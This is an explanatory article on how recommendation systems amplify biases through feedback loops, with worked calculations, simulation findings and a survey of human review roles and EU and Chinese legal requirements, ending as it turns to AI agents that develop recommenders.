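# Human review of automated recommendation systems as a check on biased feedback

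## How do recommendation systems come to learn from biased feedback?

A recommendation system is software that chooses which videos, products, news articles, posts or advertisements each user of an online service sees, and in what order. Most recommendation systems estimate what a person will like from records of past behaviour, and their operators retrain them as new records come in. But those records describe how people responded to items that the system itself had picked, so an early mistake in the picking can pass into the next version and grow. One common proposal is to have people check the system by rating items, editing selections, approving changes to the model or monitoring its results. Whether such checks can work depends first on how the bias gets into the data.

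### One cycle of the pipeline

A recommendation pipeline selects candidate items, ranks them, shows them, logs the response and retrains on the log. Suppose a reader opens a news app with 100,000 articles in its archive. The app first cuts the archive to a few hundred candidates. In the usual design, described in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), one neural network represents the reader as a list of numbers, a second does the same for each article, and the app keeps the articles whose numbers best match the reader's. A slower, more detailed model then estimates how likely the reader is to click on each candidate and sorts the candidates by that estimate. The app shows the top ten, and the reader opens two.

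Those two clicks are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as clicks, purchases or watch time that the operator reads as a sign of preference. Implicit feedback is plentiful, but it shows what readers like more clearly than what they dislike. A click suggests interest, while *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives two possible explanations for a missing click: the reader did not want the article, or did not know it was there. The reader could not click on the other 99,990 articles because the app did not show them, so the log contains no evidence of whether the reader would have liked them. Training still needs examples of what the reader dislikes, and it commonly uses articles without a recorded click.

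According to the same survey, the operator wants a model with the smallest average error over all pairs of users and items, but training minimises the average error over only the pairs in the log. If the logged pairs were a random sample of all pairs, their average error would be a fair estimate of the average over all pairs, and a big enough log would give a nearly optimal model. Because they are not a random sample, a gap between the two averages remains however large the log becomes. Even a well-filled dataset contains only a small share of the possible pairs. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) used a public dataset from the film-rating site MovieLens in which 6,040 people gave about a million ratings to 3,706 films, or 4.5% of the possible pairs.

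The operator then retrains the model on the enlarged log, and the new model picks the next day's candidates. This cycle is a feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes the data for its next training. A compounding bias is a distortion that grows over successive rounds of showing, logging and retraining.

### Four kinds of bias

Chen and colleagues identify seven biases in recommendation and criticize earlier papers for using the same word for different biases. The discussion below mainly concerns four of the seven.

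Selection bias arises because users choose what to rate. Most people who rate a horror film chose to watch it because they like horror, so its average rating is higher than it would be if randomly chosen viewers rated it. In one survey that Chen and colleagues cite, researchers asked people to rate randomly chosen items and compared the answers with ordinary ratings. When people chose what to rate, they tended to pick items they liked and items they found especially good or bad.

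Exposure is how often and how prominently the system shows an item. Exposure bias arises because users see only part of the catalogue, so a missing click does not always mean dislike. If a shop never shows left-handed scissors to a left-handed customer, its log will contain no purchase of them, and the next model trained on that log may rank the scissors low for that customer.

Position bias is people's tendency to click on items near the top of a list whether or not those items suit them best. If two equally good headlines in first and sixth place trade positions, most of the clicks will go to the one that is now first. This happens because users examine only the first few entries, and because they trust the order and overrate what they find at the top.

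Popularity bias occurs when a system's output includes popular items more often than their popularity warrants. For example, a novel might account for 5% of a bookshop's sales but fill 15% of its recommendation slots. The extra slots bring the novel more clicks, partly through position bias, so the next training set contains even more clicks on it.

### How a small lead grows

A small calculation shows how an early lead grows. Suppose two articles are equally good, and each gets a click from 10% of the people who see it. By luck, the first starts with 12 recorded clicks and the second with 8. Each day the system divides 1,000 impressions (single showings) between them in proportion to the square of each article's total clicks. On the first day the ratio is 144 to 64, so the first article gets 692 impressions and, at 10%, about 69 new clicks. The table shows the expected values for the following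 days.

| Day | Total clicks at start (first / second) | First article's share of exposure | New clicks (first / second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 / 8 | 69% | 69 / 31 |
| 2 | 81 / 39 | 81% | 81 / 19 |
| 3 | 163 / 57 | 89% | 89 / 11 |

On day four the share would reach 93%, although the articles have not changed and both would still have a click rate of 10% per impression. The lead grows because squaring turns a click ratio of 1.5 to 1 into an exposure ratio of 2.25 to 1. New clicks then arrive in that higher ratio, which raises the ratio of total clicks.

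Division in simple proportion behaves differently. Let the articles have *a* and *b* clicks. The first gets a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the impressions and so expects 100 × *a*/(*a* + *b*) new clicks out of 100. Its new share of all clicks is

(*a* + 100*a*/(*a* + *b*)) / (*a* + *b* + 100) = *a*/(*a* + *b*),

which is the share it had before. With 12 and 8 clicks, the first article gets 600 impressions and 60 clicks, the totals become 72 and 48, and its share stays at 60%. In any single run chance will move the figure up or down, but the average over many runs does not move. Simple proportion also never removes the lead. Two equally good articles ought to split the exposure evenly, and the lucky start remains in the totals for good.

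Squaring stands in for the effect of a ranked list. De Pasquale and colleagues note that ranking concentrates attention at the top, so small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

### Five feedback loops

The two articles illustrate one way a system's output can become its input. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five such feedback loops, according to which part of an automated decision process the decision alters. Their scheme also covers lending, hiring and policing. They link the loops to three broad biases. Representation bias means that the data under-represent part of the population. Measurement bias means that the recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the intended one, often more so for some groups than for others. Historical bias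 means that the data are accurate but reflect conditions that earlier unfair treatment produced.

| Loop | What the recommendation alters | Bias it can affect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who stays on the service | Representation | Users with poor recommendations leave, and the log loses people like them |
| Individual | A person's actual interests or opinions | Historical | A run of political articles shifts a reader's views |
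| Feature | The measured traits that the model takes as input | Measurement | Viewing time depends on what the system suggested |
| ML model | Which examples enter the training data | Representation | No response arrives for items the system held back |
| Outcome | The response itself | Measurement | A recommendation makes a click more likely |

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. In the sampling case, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed at that size. In the outcome case, getting a recommendation raised a user's chance of clicking by 20%, and not getting one lowered it by the same amount. An initially unbiased model came to overestimate one group's true interest and underestimate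 the other's, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A feedback loop can also correct a bias. In the feature simulation, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, and new clicks gradually corrected the estimate. In the ML model simulation, predictions became accurate quickly for the more interested group and much later for the other. They improved for the second group only because noise in the data occasionally led the system to show the item to people it would otherwise have passed over. Whether a loop does harm therefore depends on whether it keeps bringing in evidence that could correct the error.

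The ML model loop matters most for recommenders because any system that retrains on responses to its own selections has one. This loop alone explains the two-article example. The outcome loop usually accompanies it, because prominence itself attracts clicks. Both loops distort the evidence about what people want. De Pasquale and colleagues concentrate on the sampling and individual loops among users, and on the rich-get-richer effect among content creators. The sampling and individual loops change the people, so even a perfectly accurate log would record the result as genuine demand.

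In the paper's example of the individual loop, a reader's interest in a topic is a number *x* between 0 and 1. If *x* is above 0.5, the system recommends the topic (*r* = 1); otherwise it does not (*r* = 0). The interest then moves to (1 − α)*x* + α*r*, where the constant α sets how impressionable the reader is. With α at 0.1, two readers who start at 0.51 and 0.49 end up at about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten rounds. This result depends on the assumption that people drift towards whatever they see, and the paper acknowledges that real engagement is messier, since people also engage with material that offends or enrages them.

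### What simulations have found

Researchers outside the platforms can seldom experiment on a live recommender over many retrainings, so most of what they know about the feedback loop comes from simulations. The results are stronger on how the loop affects the popularity of items than on whether it makes users' choices more alike.

Mansoury and colleagues argued that recommendations can make the data they learn from increasingly skewed toward popular items, then tested this in a simulation. Suppose recommended items are on average more popular than the items in the data, by an amount θ. If users add *K* new interactions to a dataset of size *D*, the average popularity in the data rises by *K*θ/(*D* + *K*). Adding six thousand interactions to a million would raise the average by about 0.6% of θ. This increase is small, but it recurs every round as long as θ stays above zero. In the test, they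 ran three algorithms on the MovieLens ratings for 20 rounds, adding simulated choices to each user's history. The average popularity of recommended films rose under all three. The recorded tastes of women, who made up 28% of the users, moved further from their starting point than those of men. However, the simulated users chose items by their rank in the list rather than by taste, so they had little means of resisting the system. Mansoury and colleagues also stress that the changes were in the system's record of people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

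Later work with more realistic assumptions supports the main finding but limits how widely it applies. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that the loop concentrates purchases on fewer items under most of the recommenders it covers. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of monthly retraining for eight recommenders, using purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from the music service Last.fm. They varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are chosen equally often and approaches 1 when nearly all choices go to a few items. On the Amazon data, the coefficient for one recommender ended at 0.71 when users never followed it and 0.95 when they always did. On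 the Last.fm data, the differences were slight. On both datasets, concentration rose more and more slowly and seemed to approach a ceiling, which is evidence against the idea that the bias grows without limit.

The claim that the loop makes people more alike is more disputed. The best-known evidence for it comes from Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). They simulated communities of 100 users and compared each recommender with an ideal one that knew every user's true preferences. Some similarity is expected, because people with similar tastes should end up with similar items. When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the effect then faded. When they were retrained every round, the excess similarity kept growing without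 any added benefit to users. The users who benefited least had generally become most like their nearest neighbours.

*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) objected that Chaney and colleagues had compared each user with the one the algorithm rated most similar, a pairing that changes with every retraining. When the critics instead paired users by their true, stable preferences, they no longer found that every recommender homogenises people beyond the ideal. The objection has force, but it does not apply to a second comparison in the original paper, which paired users at random. In that comparison, every recommender except the random one still made users more alike than the ideal did. Newer simulations suggest that the effect varies by recommender and dataset. In the 2025 framework, some recommenders made users more alike and others preserved their differences. Barlacchi and colleagues found that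 as adoption went from none to full, three recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases on Amazon, while none raised it by more than about 15% on Last.fm.

A third line of work examines how a single person's interests narrow. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, call an interest degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They proved that this happens with certainty under mild conditions. The system must keep showing the item, and there must be a level of interest above which a further rise is always possible and below which a further fall is always possible. In their simulations, a more accurate system produced the drift sooner because it found the items for which interest reinforced itself fastest. Random recommendation also produced the drift, but slowly. Like the ten-round calculation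 above, the model assumes that clicking increases interest, and the theorem does not establish how often this is true of people.

Barlacchi and colleagues also found narrowing, though the result depends on the comparison. At the end of the two simulated years, Last.fm listeners who followed recommendations more often had more varied consumption than those who followed them less. But variety fell month by month at every level of adoption, and at a similar pace, so it is hard to attribute the whole decline to the recommender. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were already popular or already in their own history, so their habits may account for part of the decline.

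### Three kinds of overfitting

Ordinary testing often fails to expose these distortions before a new model goes live because of overfitting. Overfitting here means an improvement on the logged data, or on the quantity being optimised, that does not hold for fresh data or for what the operator wants. The term covers three different faults.

The most familiar problem is overfitting to a reused test set. An engineer who tries fifty versions of a ranker on the same test data and keeps the best scorer has selected partly for quality and partly for luck on that data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explained why the usual statistical correction for many trials is not enough. It assumes the trials were fixed in advance, but engineers choose each new version based on earlier scores. Information about the test set therefore leaks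 into the design, and the set is no longer an independent check.

Tuning on the test set may do only modest damage in practice. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they picked the best of 30 settings twice, once on separate validation data and once on the test set. Picking on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but often by little compared with the variation from other sources, such as how the data happened to be split. When all models were tuned on the test set, their ranking hardly changed. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data was still unfair.

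None of the five benchmarks involves recommendation, a field where researchers reuse the same datasets heavily. According to *Algorithm Performance Spaces for Strategic Dataset Selection* (2025), researchers test new recommenders on only a handful of the available datasets, mostly those from MovieLens and Amazon. The paper also cites a check that could not reproduce 11 of 18 recent studies of new algorithms. Heavy reuse makes overfitting possible but does not prove that it happened, and studies can fail to reproduce for other reasons.

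A recommender can also overfit to the system's own log, and testing it on new data from the same log does not solve the problem. Chaney and colleagues observed that models tend to score better on such data when they resemble the model that produced it. Suppose a news app never shows local reporting, and an engineer builds a ranker that puts local stories first. The log contains no clicks on local stories, so the test counts the new ranker's top suggestions as errors, while a near copy of the old ranker scores well. Research that uses MovieLens data faces the same problem, because the site recommends films by collaborative filtering, a method that infers one person's taste from the behaviour of others. Collaborative filtering algorithms will probably score better on this data than they deserve. Chaney and colleagues advised operators at least to record which recommendations were on display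 when a user acted, because without that record nobody can later separate the system's influence from the user's preference.

The last fault is overfitting to a proxy metric, a measurable quantity such as watch time that the operator optimises in place of the real goal. De Pasquale and colleagues write that most recommenders optimise mainly for engagement, and that creators respond by moving towards emotionally charged or sensational formats. Pagan and colleagues describe how a person can click on something of no interest to them because the system recommended it, and then get more of the same. These are arguments and simulations, and neither paper measures how far engagement departs from satisfaction on a real platform. Fresh test data would reveal luck with an old test set, and data from randomly chosen recommendations would reveal dependence on the system's own log, but neither would reveal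 this fault, because the gain in watch time is real. To find it, somebody has to compare watch time with another measure of what users value.

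## Where can people be placed in the pipeline, and where does the law require them?

An operator needs somebody's judgement from outside the log to tell whether a gain in watch time is worth having. People can supply it at several points in the pipeline by rating recommendations, holding items back, rearranging lists, correcting their own feeds, approving new models or auditing the company. These roles differ in what the person sees, what they may change, and whether the change enters the data for the next round of training.

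### In, on and over the loop

A person is *in the loop* if each decision needs that person's approval, as when an advertisement cannot run until a staff member approves it. A person *on the loop* watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, like an engineer who sees complaints rise sharply and switches a feed back to last week's model. A person *over the loop* sets the system's goals and reviews its overall results, like an executive who tells the ranking team to aim for satisfaction instead of watch time and reads a report on it each quarter.

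No large recommender can keep a person in the loop for every list it shows. Google's search engine, which ranks web pages much as a recommender ranks items, handles billions of searches a day, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. People can approve each decision only where there are fewer decisions to make, such as those about new advertisements or changes to the ranking model. Someone who approves every new version of a ranker is therefore both in the loop for the versions and over the loop for the lists they produce.

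Researchers who study recommendation systems use "human in the loop" more loosely, for almost any design that asks people for input. Two of the three proposals described below are called "human in the loop", although nobody in them approves a recommendation. Crick (2026), a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Human rights in the loop* against treating the phrase as a sufficient description of oversight. Crick would ask what the person can know and do, under what conditions, and what happens if they disagree with the system.

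### Raters and surveys

Raters are people an operator pays to judge a sample of recommendations against written criteria. Fortune (2015) reported that Facebook employed 1,000 of them. Operators also survey ordinary users, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Raters and survey respondents score an item or a list but cannot alter anyone's feed. Their scores affect the next model only if engineers use them to compare versions or as a training signal alongside clicks.

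*Improving Recommender Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Ustalov et al., 2022), a conference tutorial, starts from the premise that recommendations still do not match what people prefer. It teaches a way to evaluate them using crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. An engineer sends the workers a sample of the system's recommendations, checks the quality of their answers, and combines the answers into a reference dataset. The engineer can then score the ranker against this dataset before any user sees the ranker's output.

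Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, lists pairwise comparison in its published outline for the tutorial. In this method, workers choose the better of two items. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to combine such choices, gives each item a positive strength *s* and sets the probability that a worker prefers item *i* to item *j* at *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). If 75 of 100 workers prefer article A to article B, A's strength is three times B's. If 60 of 100 prefer B to C, B's strength is 1.5 times C's. A's strength is then 4.5 times C's, so the model predicts that 4.5/5.5 of the workers, or 82%, would prefer A to C. The engineer therefore does not have to pay workers to compare every pair.

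Workers can also grade items directly, and their grades can be combined into a score for the whole list. One common measure, discounted cumulative gain, divides each item's grade by log₂(rank + 1) and adds up the results. A list of items graded 3, 2 and 0, in that order, scores 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26. The same items in reverse order score 2.76.

Crowd judgements can help reduce overfitting to the system's own log. In the earlier example of a news app that never shows local reporting, a worker could give a high grade to a local story that no reader had the chance to click on. But this works only if the engineer includes local stories in the sample, and a sample of the current system's recommendations would contain none. Crowd workers also judge on behalf of users they do not know, so their judgements are more useful for assessing general quality than personal taste. The tutorial teaches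 a procedure but offers no evidence of how much bias it removes.

*The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) proposes expert ratings for software that picks which reports an intelligence analyst reads each day. If such software learned from clicks, analysts who tended to open reports on one subject would get more of them. Stray also expects a slower loop. Analysts influence what intelligence their agencies gather, so a slanted selection of reports can lead to slanted collection of new ones. According to an account cited in the paper, policymakers repeatedly urged agencies to look into certain threats before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the quantity of reporting that followed made those threats seem larger than they were. Political pressure caused that distortion, but Stray argues that a recommender could have a similar effect.

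American intelligence agencies already have the IC Rating Scale, which measures whether a report meets their official analytic standards. Under Stray's proposal, people would use this scale or a similar one to score a sample of the recommender's output on several aspects of quality. Before deploying a change, developers would compare scores for the old and new versions in an A/B test, a live experiment that gives each version to a randomly chosen group of users. They would also train a second model to predict the scores people would give to unrated reports, and rank reports partly by those predictions.

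The second use of ratings is to train a predictor that scores the reports nobody rated. Suppose the system recommends 50,000 reports a month and analysts have time to rate 500. The average of those 500 ratings can reveal a general decline in quality, but only after the fact, and it doesn't help an analyst whose own reports nobody rated. A predictor trained on the 500 can score all the others, and the system can use those scores in its ranking. Suppose one report has a 30% predicted chance of a click and a predicted quality of 0.2 out of 1, while another has 20% and 0.8. Ranking by clicks alone would put the first report on top, but ranking by the sum of the two numbers puts the second on top, with 1.0 against 0.5.

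YouTube and Facebook already rank content partly by predicted survey answers. Stray did not test this technique on intelligence reports, and leaves open who would rate the reports, which scale they should use and how many ratings would be enough. Ratings can also be inconsistent, and analysts have biases of their own. Stray concludes that human feedback could make a system "as unbiased as a careful human analyst, but not better".

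Another open question is what people should rate. Most platform surveys ask about a single item, but Stray suggests that people might give more useful answers about a set of recommendations or a longer period of use. The choice matters for exposure bias because twenty reports on the same weapons programme might each deserve a high score, and only someone who looked at the whole set would notice that they had crowded out every other subject. Even that person would see only what the system had selected, unless the operator added some reports the system had left out.

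### Item review before wide distribution

In item review, a person checks a single post, product or advertisement before it reaches a large audience, and may approve it, block it or limit its reach. The item may come up for review because an automatic filter flagged it or because its audience is growing fast. Google uses a narrow version in its search engine, where staff may, in limited and well-defined situations, manually block content that breaks the law or company policy. When they find other kinds of poor results, they look for the underlying problem and change the system for many queries at once.

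A reviewer's decision affects the next training round mainly by changing which items users see. A blocked item collects no more clicks, so unless the operator records the block, the item looks in the log like one that nobody wanted. The operator can also train a model directly on these decisions to predict what reviewers would reject.

Even a temporary hold can reduce an article's exposure after it is approved. Suppose two equally good articles again share 1,000 impressions a day under the squaring rule from the earlier calculation, but this time both start with 10 clicks. If a reviewer holds the second article for a day and then approves it, the first gets all 1,000 impressions that day and about 100 new clicks. The next morning the totals are 110 and 10, and their squares are 12,100 and 100, so the newly approved article gets about 8 of the day's 1,000 impressions. To undo the effect of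 the delay, the operator could rank articles by clicks per impression or guarantee the late one some exposure.

### Editors who set or override rankings

An editor arranges the items on a front page or in a list. The editor may pin a story in first place, move another down, or set a rule such as "at least two local stories in the first ten". The override can take effect after the model has scored the candidates, which leaves the model unchanged until the next retraining. Google does not have editors choose or arrange its search results.

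The editor's choice affects the next model through readers' responses. Suppose a headline in sixth place gets clicks from 3% of readers, and the same headline in first place gets 9%. If an editor pins it to first place, the log records the higher rate, and a model that doesn't account for position will overestimate the story's appeal. The story may then stay near the top after the editor removes the pin. Chaney and colleagues advise recording which recommendations were on display, and that advice applies here too. If the log also shows which positions an editor chose, engineers can correct for them or leave those clicks out of training.

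Editors can also add evidence that the system would not gather on its own. An editor who shows a neglected local story to 10,000 readers deliberately produces such evidence, as random noise did in Pagan and colleagues' simulation of the ML model loop. However, editors do not choose stories at random, so the responses still cannot represent the whole catalogue.

### Users who correct their own feeds

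Users see only their own feed, and a correction may concern one post or a whole subject. Services also use corrections differently. Hiding a post on Facebook trains the system to deliver fewer posts like it, according to *User Control*, a page by Facebook's owner, Meta. The "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on Reels, Meta's short videos, have a less lasting effect. They temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of that video and others like it, Social Media Today reported. Training changes what the model predicts, whereas a temporary score change can lapse without altering the model, apart from any effect of users' clicks in the meantime.

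On 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that accept ordinary language. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can add or remove interests by typing into a chatbot prompt. Trattner (2026) explains in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* that a large language model interprets the request and the system combines it with the signals it already uses, and that recommendations can change within the same session.

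When a system combines a user's explicit requests with their behaviour, later behaviour may cancel a request. Suppose a feed takes 3 points off a topic's score when a user asks for less of it, then adds 1 point for every later click on that topic. After three clicks, perhaps on alarming headlines the user opened out of worry, the request no longer has any effect. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that an explicit removal should last for a stated period unless the user changes it, while a milder "show less" may adapt to behaviour. TikTok says its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely. Instagram offers a full reset, but then starts personalising recommendations again from whatever the user does next.

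Stray doubts that user controls would remedy feedback loops even if many people used them, because users must notice a bias before they can correct it. If the loop has changed what a person believes or wants, the feed may look right to them. Stray still sees some value in controls that let analysts ask for more varied sources, a longer period or evidence against their current view, because they can make these requests routinely without having noticed any bias.

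A conversational recommender asks users what they want before it recommends anything. Popcorn, a system from 2021, chooses its questions partly to counter popularity bias. Its developers give the example of someone who has watched films such as *Star Wars* but might prefer a less popular crime thriller this time. A system that relies on viewing history may predict that this person wants more popular science fiction, and so be unlikely to ask about genre. Answers can also be unevenly distributed. In the film data used for Popcorn, Columbia Pictures, Lions Gate Films and Disney made up over half of the records, although the production company attribute had more than 15 values.

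Popcorn has three parts. The first turns the user's history and answers so far into a list of numbers, giving more weight to the past items that seem relevant to the present conversation. The second uses those numbers to decide whether to ask about another attribute or to make a recommendation. The third ranks the items when the second decides that it is time to recommend. The deciding part learns by trial and error from three rewards:

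- **Success:** 1 if the user accepts a recommendation, and −1 if the user rejects it or leaves.
- **Conversation:** −0.1 when the user answers a question, and −0.5 when the user has no preference to give. The small penalty for answered questions discourages long conversations.
- **Popularity:** *e*^(−*b*), where *b* is the expected popularity bias across the attributes that the system has not yet asked about. The reward grows as *b* falls.

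Popcorn sorts the three long-run reward totals from lowest to highest and weights them 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. This makes it harder for a high success rate to make up for heavy popularity bias than if the rewards were simply added up. The conversation total is always negative, because both of its rewards are penalties, while the popularity total is always positive. Suppose the totals are −0.3 for conversation, 0.4 for popularity and 0.9 for success. A small improvement in popularity then counts twice as much as an equal improvement in success, and one in conversation counts four times as much.

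In tests on film data and Yelp reviews, Popcorn reduced popularity bias while giving good recommendations. Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Popularity Bias in Conversational Recommender Systems*, also reduced the bias and improved overall performance, using a method that works with different conversational recommenders. But no live users took part in Popcorn's Yelp test. The developers treated passages from existing reviews as answers to the system's questions. The test therefore shows that the method can use such answers, but not whether people would give them or how the benefit would carry over between rounds of training. An answer guides the current conversation, but it affects the next model only if the operator keeps the conversation and trains on it.

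### Launch review

In a launch review, a person looks at test results for a changed model or ranking rule and decides whether it goes live. The reviewer does not adjust individual recommendations. Google has published 2023 figures for each stage of this process in its search engine.

| Stage | Number in 2023 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests | 719,326 | Outside raters judge how well pages answer a request and how trustworthy they are |
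| Side-by-side experiments | 124,942 | Raters see results with and without a proposed change, and explain which they prefer |
| Live experiments | 16,871 | Engineers give the change to a small share of users, usually 0.1% at first, and compare them with a control group |
| Launches | 4,781 | Reviewers approve the change for release |

In the live experiments, the engineers measure, among other things, what people click on, how long they take to click and whether they abandon a search. Experienced engineers, search analysts, and legal and privacy experts then review the evidence and decide whether to approve each change. They approved about 13 changes a day. Dividing launches by experiments would not give an approval rate, because one change may go through several experiments. Google says there are more than 10,000 raters, who all use the same published guidelines.

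Google's reviewers use raters' scores to compare two versions of the whole system, which is the first of Stray's two uses. The scores do not directly affect the ranking of any page, so it is harder for the ranker to exploit quirks in the way raters judge. Those quirks still have some influence, because engineers keep the versions that raters prefer. The scores also give reviewers something to compare with clicks. If people click more under a new version but raters prefer the old results, reviewers have reason to suspect that clicks have become a poor proxy metric.

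Deciding whether to launch a change has a broad effect on the next training round, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the change. The approved version determines which items are shown to users everywhere, and therefore which responses enter the next log.

### Outside audit

An outside auditor examines the system on behalf of a regulator or the public, or because the law requires the company to commission an audit. An auditor with full access sees internal data, documents and test results, while one without it may see only what the service shows to test accounts. Auditors cannot change the pipeline, so their findings affect the next training round only if the company acts on them or a regulator forces it to.

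Trattner suggests that an auditor of user controls could test, for example, whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline. Both tests require observing the same feed repeatedly. An auditor who checked only once, on the day after the user's request, could find that the control works and miss its later failure.

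### What the law requires

European and Chinese law together touch on all these placements except raters and surveys. Most duties apply only to certain services or decisions, and few require a person to approve anything. In the table, DSA stands for the EU's Digital Services Act, and "very large" services are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Law | Who must comply | Main requirement | Closest placement |
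|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make important decisions about people solely by automated means | Human intervention at the affected person's request | Item review |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A design that people can oversee, override and stop | Item review, or a person on the loop |
| DSA, Article 20 | Online platforms, apart from small ones | Qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints | Item review |
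| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms, apart from small ones | An explanation of the recommender and of the user's options | User correction |
| DSA, Article 38 | Very large services | At least one option that does not rely on profiling | User correction |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large services | Yearly assessment of systemic risks, and measures against them | Launch review |
| DSA, Article 37 | Very large services | Yearly independent audit | Outside audit |
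| China's 2022 provisions, Article 11 | Providers of algorithmic recommendation services | Mechanisms for manual intervention and user choice | Editors |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Crick points out that people may not know an automated system influenced the outcome, which is a practical obstacle to contesting it.

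A film recommendation will rarely affect anyone that seriously. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said much the same of most targeted advertising, but noted possible exceptions, such as repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. Hiring and lending are closer to the article's central cases. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a ranked list of job applicants might count as a decision even though a recruiter makes the final choice.

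Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those intended to place targeted job advertisements, filter job applications, assess creditworthiness or influence how people vote. Ordinary recommenders for videos, shopping and news are not on the Act's high-risk list. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social media platforms, but the final Act left them out. Crick summarises Article 14 as calling for awareness of the system's limits and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Where appropriate, people must also be able to disregard, override or stop an output.

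Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply to these listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, so the date in force depends on the amended text. Article 15, which explicitly mentions feedback loops, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It does not specify that a human reviewer should do this.

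The Digital Services Act deals with ordinary feeds more directly and gives users choices about them. According to Trattner's summary, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them directly. Neither Article 27 nor Article 38 creates a general right to a full reset. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets. The guidelines are voluntary, but they inform the assessment of whether platforms meet their legal duties towards minors.

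The option without profiling in Article 38 can still have popularity bias. A list of the day's most-clicked articles uses no personal profile, but it favours articles that already have the most clicks.

Articles 34 and 35 come closest to requiring launch review. Very large services must assess risks, including those to fundamental rights and civic discourse, every year and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider their recommenders, and Article 35 lists testing and adapting them among its measures. Neither article requires a person to approve each new model. Routine retraining does not clearly count as a new function, so a bias that grows a little with each version might go unexamined until the yearly assessment.

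The company pays for the audit under Article 37. The auditor must have access to all relevant data and premises, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor also recommends changes. The company then has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will make them or justifies not doing so. Article 20 contains the Act's most explicit requirement for human judgement. When a user complains that a platform removed or demoted a post, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and may not rely solely on automation.

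China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, come closest to requiring editors. Article 11 requires providers to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and user choice, and to present information that accords with mainstream values in prominent places such as front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows. This duty covers ordinary feeds, but its purpose is to control what appears prominently, not to correct bias in the data. A company could have editors choose its trending topics while clicks continued to skew the rest of the feed.

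People disagree about how much human involvement is enough. Crick reports that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. A reviewer of an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's proposals are recommendations to the government and do not change current UK law. Crick also cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that such policies often expect people to do things that, on the evidence, they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false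 reassurance about flawed systems.

The committee wrote its standard for automated decisions about individuals, but the standard is also useful for recommenders. An item reviewer who sees only the system's score and an approve button would not meet the standard, because they have too little information. A launch reviewer may have full authority to stop a release but still lack an independent view if all the test results come from logs that the recommender helped produce.

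## What is left for people to review when AI agents develop the recommender?

A launch reviewer's job becomes even harder when software writes the change, runs the test and drafts the case for launch. Several large companies now use agents built on language models to develop their recommenders. An agent plans a task, writes and runs code, reads the results and chooses what to try next. Engineers used to do all of this themselves, and Meta estimates that one full cycle on an advertising model took them days to weeks.

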